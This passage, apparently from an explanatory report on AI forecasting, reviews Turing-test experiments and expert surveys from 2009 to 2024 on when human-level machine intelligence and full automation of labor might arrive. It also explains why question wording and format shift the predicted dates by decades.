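| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not reported |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

The low scores for ELIZA show that the judges weren't just guessing, yet they picked GPT-4.5 far more often than the human it was paired with. The machines' success depended on the persona the researchers had written for them. It didn't depend on very short chats, since tripling the time made no difference to LLaMa's score.

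*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a smaller test in Finnish, had a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, judges may still be able to identify the machine about two times in three.

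Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found the opposite when they followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human. They consider it premature to claim that language models have passed the test. Their stricter procedure may explain some of the difference, but GPT-4 is also an older model, and Jones and Bergen's judges easily spotted the related GPT-4o. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, word association and estimating colours, and found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing.

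Machines have passed five-minute and fifteen-minute tests against ordinary judges. These experiments don't show whether they could pass the one-hour version that Baum and colleagues recommended, let alone questioning by specialists or the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet. If the shorter tests count, the milestone arrived by 2025, when Jones and Bergen first released their results. That is 15 years before the survey's median, but within the range the respondents thought possible. Spreading their probability evenly between 2020 and 2040 gives about a 20% chance by 2025.

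Passing the Turing test 15 years early does not mean that AGI also arrived 15 years early. According to Müller and Bostrom, the 2009 survey relied on the assumption that the test captures all and only human intelligent behaviour. Their own claim was weaker, that a machine able to do most human jobs would very likely pass the test. That can be true even if many machines that pass can't do most jobs. A few lines of instructions about slang raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, but presumably did not improve its ability to run a laboratory or manage a budget.

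The two respondents who said a machine would have to fake human weaknesses understood the test well. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to think that typos and gaps in knowledge came from a person. Bergen now says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". But the two respondents expected this faking to make the test hard, and a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing needed little more than a good prompt to do it.

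The survey's 2040 median is therefore a forecast of when a machine will converse convincingly. To convert it into a date for AGI, we would need to know what else each respondent thought such a machine could do. OpenAI, which made GPT-4.5, did not treat passing the Turing test as proof of AGI either. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI agreed with Microsoft in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes replacing the Turing test with a "Turing-AGI Test". It would give a machine or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and ordinary office software, and test them on work instead of conversation, much as Nilsson had suggested in 2005.

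## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012 and 2013

The 2009 survey covered only people at an AGI conference. In November 2012, Müller and Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started a larger survey that also included people with no special attachment to AGI. Bostrom wanted the results for a book, but they stress that they were trying to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

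| Group | When asked | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
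| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Most people at the philosophy conference did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI attendees were nearly all technical researchers who wanted the field to return to general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors were senior, older than the average academic and often American. More than two-thirds of the replies came from the philosophy and AGI conferences. The other 55 came from the Greek association and the most-cited authors.

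### The dates

Assuming no major disruption to science, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, here a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These are the median answers:

| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
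| Most-cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group had so much influence because it supplied 42% of the replies. Averaging the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces 2047, so Müller and Bostrom's own summary, "around 2040-2050", describes the results better than 2040 alone. The AI Impacts list of surveys mistakenly gives the most-cited authors a median of 2040 instead of 2050.

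These medians leave out the "never" answers. Seven people gave that answer for the 50% year, too few to change the median much, but 28 did for the 90% year. Counting those 28 as later than any date would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of those who named a year, so it would probably be later than 2075.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that he thought the medians put too little weight on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI still won't exist by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him, because AI researchers had often underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overestimated their own favourite methods. He also acknowledged that people who claimed machines would "never" do something had repeatedly been wrong. He concluded that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much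 sooner or much later.

### People who refused to answer

People who think HLMI is impossible or a confused idea may not answer a survey about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for criticizing AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, told the researchers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

To check whether such refusals had distorted the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to respond. Three did. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the philosophy attendee expected it later. Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but warn that the sample is tiny. The check would also probably have missed people like Dreyfus, since someone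 who thinks the survey is a waste of time is likely to ignore the extra email too.

### Two smaller surveys just before it

In January 2011 the same institute handed out a paper survey at its Winter Intelligence conference, and 35 people (about 41%) returned it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, call it an informal poll of a self-selected group. That year Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong, began emailing questions to researchers. He interviewed 37 people, but only 20 gave all three dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

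| Survey | What the machine must be able to do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need social skills or scientific creativity | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel | Roughly match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

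Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. Kruel's respondents gave the earliest 50% year, for a machine that needs no social skills and may be better at some of the four subjects than others. The Winter Intelligence respondents gave the latest year, for a definition that covers far more.

The respondents also differed. AI Impacts found usable predictions from 27 of Kruel's interviewees and classed ten of them as AGI researchers. The 35 Winter Intelligence respondents included philosophers, software engineers and roboticists, and the middle half of their estimates for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving ran from 2040 to 2080. With that much disagreement within one group, a gap of ten or fifteen years between two small surveys isn't surprising.

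The surveys differ more on the 90% year. The Winter Intelligence median was 2150, which is 75 years later than Müller and Bostrom's and closer to what Bostrom thought reasonable. Nils Nilsson, who had proposed the employment test, gave Kruel 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10%, 50% and 90% years. Bostrom considered these answers fairly typical of experts in the area.

### Do AGI researchers give earlier dates?

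In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group gave dates a little earlier than the other groups did. Its 50% year was eight to ten years earlier than theirs, but its 10% year was about the same. Its 90% year was only five years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The averages, which very late answers affect strongly, were almost the same, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors.

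Public statements show a bigger gap. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses a collection of published predictions arranged by MIRI to compare when different groups seemed to think human-level AI would become more likely than not. For statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of each group differed by about five years, and the most pessimistic by at least sixty. But this comparison is based on 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, made over at least 12 years.

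A survey from 2018 is better evidence, because researchers put the same questions to both kinds of people in the same summer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, collected 119 complete answers from two mainstream AI conferences and 45 from a meeting on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. One question was how long it would take before a single, broadly capable system could do 90% of the tasks that people do for pay. After adjusting for job, region and gender, the researchers found that people at the human-level AI meeting expected a much shorter wait, about half as long if the logarithms in the analysis are natural ones. People at that meeting also gave narrower ranges, so they were more confident in their forecasts.

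Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results toward early dates. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he put the same definition of HLMI to 200 AI authors and 101 robotics experts in early 2017. The median year by which they expected a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the robotics experts. Walsh had to estimate both medians because his survey offered no option between 2050 and 2075. The later dates support his suspicion, but the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had also given a median of 2050, so the AGI group can't account for the whole difference. Walsh also surveyed 548 non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI. Their median was 2039, which suggests that early dates are not limited to people who work on AGI.

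Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher with doubts about the sample, asked fellows of the AAAI in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell compared this poll with Müller and Bostrom's survey and found the results similar. The two are compatible because "more than 25 years" covers every date after 2041, and superintelligence would normally come later than HLMI.

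AGI researchers seem to give earlier dates, perhaps by one or two decades. They may be biased or better informed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours bias as at least part of the explanation, because optimists are more likely to choose a career in AGI. AI Impacts estimates that this effect is at most about two decades, roughly the size of the gap between the groups.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, adds that the AGI researchers' dates look like those of the more optimistic half of other AI researchers. This would be expected if the optimists in AI were the ones who moved into AGI. But the notes also point out that AGI research might really be promising, and that the people closest to it would notice first. The difference between the groups can't show which explanation is right.

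### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists. How likely was it that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within thirty? The median answers were:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% |
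| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group differs from the others much more on this question than it did on dates. Its large share of the replies again affects the overall 30-year figure, which is higher than the median of each of the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This overstates the view of the most-cited authors, whose median answer was a 50% chance.

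These probabilities apply only if HLMI arrives. The most-cited authors' median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. If the second chance doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, someone who gave both answers would see a 25% chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within 30 years. Bostrom thought a quick transition was more likely than the respondents did.

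The groups also disagreed about the consequences. On average, the AGI group put a 24% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, defined on the form as existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors put it at 8% and the Greek researchers at 6%.

### Which research would lead there

Before asking when HLMI would arrive, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to it. They hoped this would make respondents think about what such a machine involves. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and chose nearly five on average.

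| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine parts for memory, reasoning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
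| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Other methods that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory (the study of how short a program can produce given data) | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

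The groups mostly agreed, except about brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group selected and none of the most-cited authors did. Respondents' choices had no relevant connection with the dates they predicted for HLMI. For instance, respondents who thought a machine needed a body didn't expect HLMI to take longer.

One row of the published table is hard to believe, because it has about 30 people apparently thinking that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Only two people answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. Some respondents may have misunderstood the option, or the table may contain a mistake.

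Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the approaches that ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. In the autumn of 2012, shortly before the first invitations went out, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had trained it on more than a million labelled pictures, using graphics chips to speed up the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their respondents an OpenAI analysis of the computing used to train landmark AI systems. That computing had doubled every 3.5 months over the six years to 2018, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. Today's language models are also neural networks trained on huge datasets.

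More than a third of respondents ticked each of these three approaches, so the group didn't overlook them. About 21 more people chose cognitive science than large datasets, not a big difference among 170. But the three were separate items on a long list, and the form couldn't show whether anyone expected the combination to matter so much. Cognitive science and hand-designed architectures have contributed much less directly to the leading systems, and brain emulation has contributed nothing obvious. Neuroscience contributed something, because the first neural networks were simplified models of brain cells.

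The third of respondents who ticked "completely unknown" methods may also have been partly right, since the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. It could count as an unknown method or as another neural network, depending on how one reads the list. Müller and Bostrom also asked what would produce HLMI, not the next decade's progress, so cognitive science could still matter for whatever current systems lack.

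## Surveys of AI conference authors, 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom's result depended a good deal on whom they invited. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts instead invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the biggest conferences on machine learning (the part of AI in which programs learn from data). They repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. An author who worked on speech recognition and never thought about AGI was as likely to be invited as one who focused on it.

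In 2022, 738 people took part, 17% of those AI Impacts contacted, so it must have invited around 4,300. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find. AI Impacts sent about 2,000 people $50 each to encourage replies. It had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, so that the researchers could hear how they understood each one.

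Most respondents had no special interest in AGI. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts' optimism is therefore much less likely to have skewed these results than those of the 2009 survey, but many of the answers must be first guesses.

### Every task and every occupation

The surveys include two versions of the question of when machines will outperform human workers. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to leave out anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

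The other version is about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, 774 people answered this version, fewer than half as many as answered the HLMI version.

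These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 10% and 50%:

| Survey | Took part | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a year that AI Impacts' short summaries of the 2022 and 2024 surveys don't give. The 10% years for 2016 come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which gives them as 9 and 20 years away.

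In all three surveys with both dates, FAOL comes more than sixty years after HLMI, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A later section discusses why. Quoting only the HLMI date gives the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its own headline figure "biasedly" leaves out the answers about full automation.

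The first survey's HLMI date of 2061 is also much later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The gap probably has more to do with who answered than with the first survey's stricter definition, which covered "every task" rather than "most human professions". The AI authors whom Toby Walsh surveyed in early 2017 gave a median of about 2061 too, even though he used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition.

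### Six years with almost no change

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, but the figure became 2060 after the researchers cleaned the data again and corrected their code.

The 2016 survey put a 50% chance of HLMI 45 years away, in 2061. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 37 years, or 2059, and announced that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter". Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier.

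The other figures moved later over the same period. The 10% year for HLMI went from 2025 to 2029, which is reasonable because people who had seen some chance of very early success had watched six years pass without it. The 50% year for full automation went from 2136 to 2164. Researchers also gave later dates for several narrower achievements. The transformer and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, both appeared during this period, so rapid progress in the field did not automatically lead experts to give earlier dates.

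An average forecast can stay the same while individual views change. If everyone who answered in 2016 had become more pessimistic and a new generation of optimists had joined the conferences, the combined date might not have changed. Detecting such shifts requires surveying the same people again.

Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited a new set of NeurIPS and ICML authors and recontacted some of the 2016 respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 researchers who received the survey took part. The results on timing come from 296 people.

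The two groups can be compared with 2016 in different ways:

- The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. This was a slightly easier milestone than HLMI, since it required almost every task instead of every task. The new respondents' views were similar to those of the people who had answered in 2016.
- The returning respondents had given a combined 50% year of 2062 for HLMI in 2016. In 2019 they gave 2076.

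So there is no sign that individual researchers were coming to expect HLMI earlier. If anything, their forecasts had moved 14 years later. But the change was not statistically significant, and so few people answered both times that it could easily have been due to chance. The safest reading is that neither the people nor their average view changed much between 2016 and 2019. Nobody has published a comparison of the same people for 2022 and 2023, when it would have been most useful.

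### Thirteen years in fourteen months

In October 2023, respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the summer of 2022. Their 50% date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also list the releases of Google's chatbot Bard, Microsoft's Bing AI Chat, and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and one called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation.

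The new systems probably changed researchers' minds, but the only evidence for this is the timing, because respondents gave dates without explaining them. Public alarm also grew as the products came out, so a researcher might have moved to an earlier date after testing GPT-4, or because colleagues were talking about AGI.

The two falls look very different, but they are about the same size as a share of the wait. Subtracting the year of each survey from its dates gives this:

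| Milestone | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

The figure for the 10% chance is rough because rounding matters with such small numbers. Otherwise, respondents seem to have shortened every wait by a bit more than a third, as they would if they thought the same amount of progress was still needed but the field was moving about one and a half times as fast. The 48-year fall is so large mainly because the original wait was so long.

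Respondents' answers about the speed of progress only partly fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked them whether their own area of AI had advanced faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. Most said the second half in every survey, with 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, while the predicted waits fell by more than a third. Respondents may have given earlier dates because they were thinking of language models, which only some of them worked on.

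Measuring from 2022 also makes the change in forecasts for full automation look larger. The forecast date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only 20 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. For HLMI, the choice of starting year makes little difference.

### Did the sample change instead?

The 2023 survey went to nearly five times as many people as the one before, and many of them had published at venues that AI Impacts had not previously covered. If authors at AAAI or IJCAI had always expected HLMI sooner than authors at NeurIPS, adding them would have made the forecast date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

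Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the earlier surveys. These respondents, about 1,600 people or 58% of the sample, had opinions very similar to those of the whole group, so the new venues can't explain the shift.

The mix of authors at the same conference can still change from one year to the next. The most worrying difference is where they studied, because in all three surveys respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023 the Asian-educated group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. But this gap is too small to explain the 13-year change in the combined forecast. Even if the 2022 survey had included nobody from this group and the 2023 survey had included nobody else, the date would have moved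 by roughly 11 years. Any realistic change in the mix would account for a year or two.

In 2023, 95% of participants finished the questionnaire, compared with 73% in 2022. Those who dropped out in 2022 might have had unusual views, but there is no particular reason to think they were more optimistic than those who finished.

Chance is a poor explanation for the change since 2022. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year. They used Yuen's test, which ignores the most extreme answers at each end so that an answer like "in 10,000 years" can't dominate the result. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference this large would turn up about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and once in 200 for full automation. The other half of the respondents, who were given years and asked for probabilities, gave much later dates, as this group always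 does in these surveys. But even they expected a shorter wait for HLMI than the two groups combined had expected in 2022.

The dates also depend on how researchers fit and combine the respondents' curves, which Adamczewski shows takes several judgement calls. AI Impacts treated both years the same way, so those choices affect the dates more than the change between them. The evidence is fairly good that the typical conference author in late 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than the typical author in mid-2022 had. The evidence that particular people changed their minds is weaker, because the survey didn't follow individuals over time.

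### The narrower tasks moved less

Respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, including folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions, writing a good high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to. Each respondent received four of the tasks, so there were about 250 estimates per task.

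The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 of these tasks. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for the other 11, and on average it moved one year earlier.

The average shift of one year for the tasks is about what one would expect from the thirteen-year shift for HLMI, because the tasks were already expected much sooner. In 2023, respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be more likely than not within ten years. If the wait for a task that looked seven years away in the summer of 2022 had shrunk by a third, the task would look between four and five years away in October 2023, and its date would have moved by just over a year. The changes were far from uniform, however, and 11 tasks moved later.

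The comparison with 2016 is weaker evidence of a steady trend. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys than in 2016. Among occupations, the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later, and only the date for AI researchers moved earlier.

Some of the 2023 answers also don't fit together. Grace and colleagues give these as the longest waits among the tasks:

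| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

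The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. HLMI, meaning a machine that does every task better than human workers, would presumably also be better at attacking them. Yet respondents expected HLMI in 24 years, three years sooner than they expected a machine to solve one of these problems. The difference is small, and different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that respondents did not consider the hardest tasks individually before giving a date for all of them.

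### Jobs that would go last

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Occupations in computing or mathematics received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), doctors and other health workers (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sport and the media (39).

Computer scientists have some reason to think that computer scientists will be the hardest to replace. If machines could do all AI research, they could presumably work out how to do the remaining jobs, so AI researchers might well be needed until near the end. But people know the difficulties of their own work much better than those of other people's, so a nurse might have given a different list.

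### Other ways to get at a date

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. For example, if someone has worked on machine translation for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the remaining four-fifths would take another 20 years.

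The median result was 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far below the 93-year wait for full automation. HLMI should come later than human-level performance in a typical area, because it requires that performance in even the slowest area. But the calculation ignores most respondents' view that their area was speeding up, so 19 years may be too long. It also depends on respondents' estimates of the distance left, which nobody can measure.

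In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if there had been only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, training data, funding, or improvement in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic improvement would have slowed it the least. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially.

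These answers don't settle the old disagreement between Kurzweil, who based his forecasts on computing power, and McCarthy, who thought new ideas were needed. The answers concern progress in the past decade, when computing may have mattered more than usual. Surprisingly many respondents said that halving an ingredient would have had no effect on progress or would have prevented all of it, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

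### From HLMI to something much smarter

Like Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues asked what would follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years, up from 50% in 2016. The 30-year estimates are much closer to that of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors (50%) than to that of their AGI researchers (90%).

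Respondents also read a short argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI. The two questions allow different amounts of time, which may explain much of the gap.

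The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although they expected HLMI much sooner in 2023. The median was 5% in both years and in 2016.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the report until September 2026. Its title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the forecast dates had moved earlier again. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of its kind at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

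Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The combined forecast in 2023 had been 2050. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but they give no sign that researchers had become more optimistic about mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026, the month the report came out.

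All the responses in this series predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey's result of 2047, although its respondents had answered only seven months after GPT-4's release. Even for the December 2024 survey, the field had changed a lot by the time the responses were published.

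## Why small changes of wording move the date by decades

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since people do their jobs by carrying out tasks. The gap is about five times as large as the much-discussed shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

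The raw answers show the gap before any statistical processing. Adamczewski tabulated these medians:

| What respondents had to estimate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

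The 40 in the last row began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

### Five explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much, but they and others have suggested several reasons.

Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same views. The FAOL date was also far later in 2016 (by 75 years) and in 2022 (by 104 years), and chance can't plausibly explain three large gaps in the same direction. Because nobody answered both questions, the survey doesn't show that any individual held contradictory views. Someone who had to answer both might have noticed the inconsistency and moved the dates closer together.

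The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question lacked. Someone who feared a world war might therefore have given a later date for FAOL. But this fear would lower a 50% chance within 40 years to a 10% chance within 50 only if respondents thought a disruption had about an 80% chance of preventing automation. Most of them probably never thought about disruption, since they saw only one version of the question and couldn't notice that the instruction was missing.

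A more promising explanation is that people think of a task as something small and well defined, and of an occupation as more than a collection of tasks. The answers about AI researchers' own work support this. In 2023, respondents expected machines that could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper to be 19 years away, HLMI to be 24 years away, and automation of the whole job of AI researcher to take longer still. The pattern was similar in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where the forecasts for automating this job ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, while the forecast for every task was 45 years. The definitions may explain part of the difference between the job and the paper. A machine had to do the job better and more cheaply than people, but for writing a paper it was enough that a well-funded laboratory could build a suitable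 system within a year.

Grace and colleagues add in the preprint that some people may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They got this idea from testing the questions on volunteers. It might explain late dates for surgeons, but it probably doesn't explain late dates for AI researchers, who mostly work at desks.

The order of the questions may matter too. Before FAOL, respondents dated four particular jobs and then one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard job may have led them to give a later date for FAOL. This can't be the full explanation, because they dated the job of AI researcher before they thought about the hardest one. AI Impacts could test the effect by leaving out the preliminary questions for some respondents.

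Finally, "full automation of labor" sounds as if machines have actually replaced everybody. Respondents were told to consider only whether this was feasible, but Grace and colleagues suspect from their testing that some thought about adoption anyway. A person might expect a hospital to keep its surgeons for decades after a machine could do their work.

The different meanings of "task" and "occupation" probably explain much of the gap, and question order and adoption some of it, but the existing data can't separate these effects. It's also unclear which date is closer to what respondents believe about AGI. The 2047 date is too early for machines that can replace people if respondents had only narrow tasks in mind when they answered the HLMI question, and the 2116 date is too late if they were thinking about hospitals' hiring decisions when they answered the FAOL question.

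### Asking for a year or for a probability

The table also shows the effect of question format. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing (the fixed-probability questions) gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year (the fixed-year questions) gave a median of only 30% for 20 years, and the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

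After AI Impacts fitted and averaged the curves, changing only the question format doubled the estimated wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years with fixed-probability questions to 34 years with fixed-year questions.

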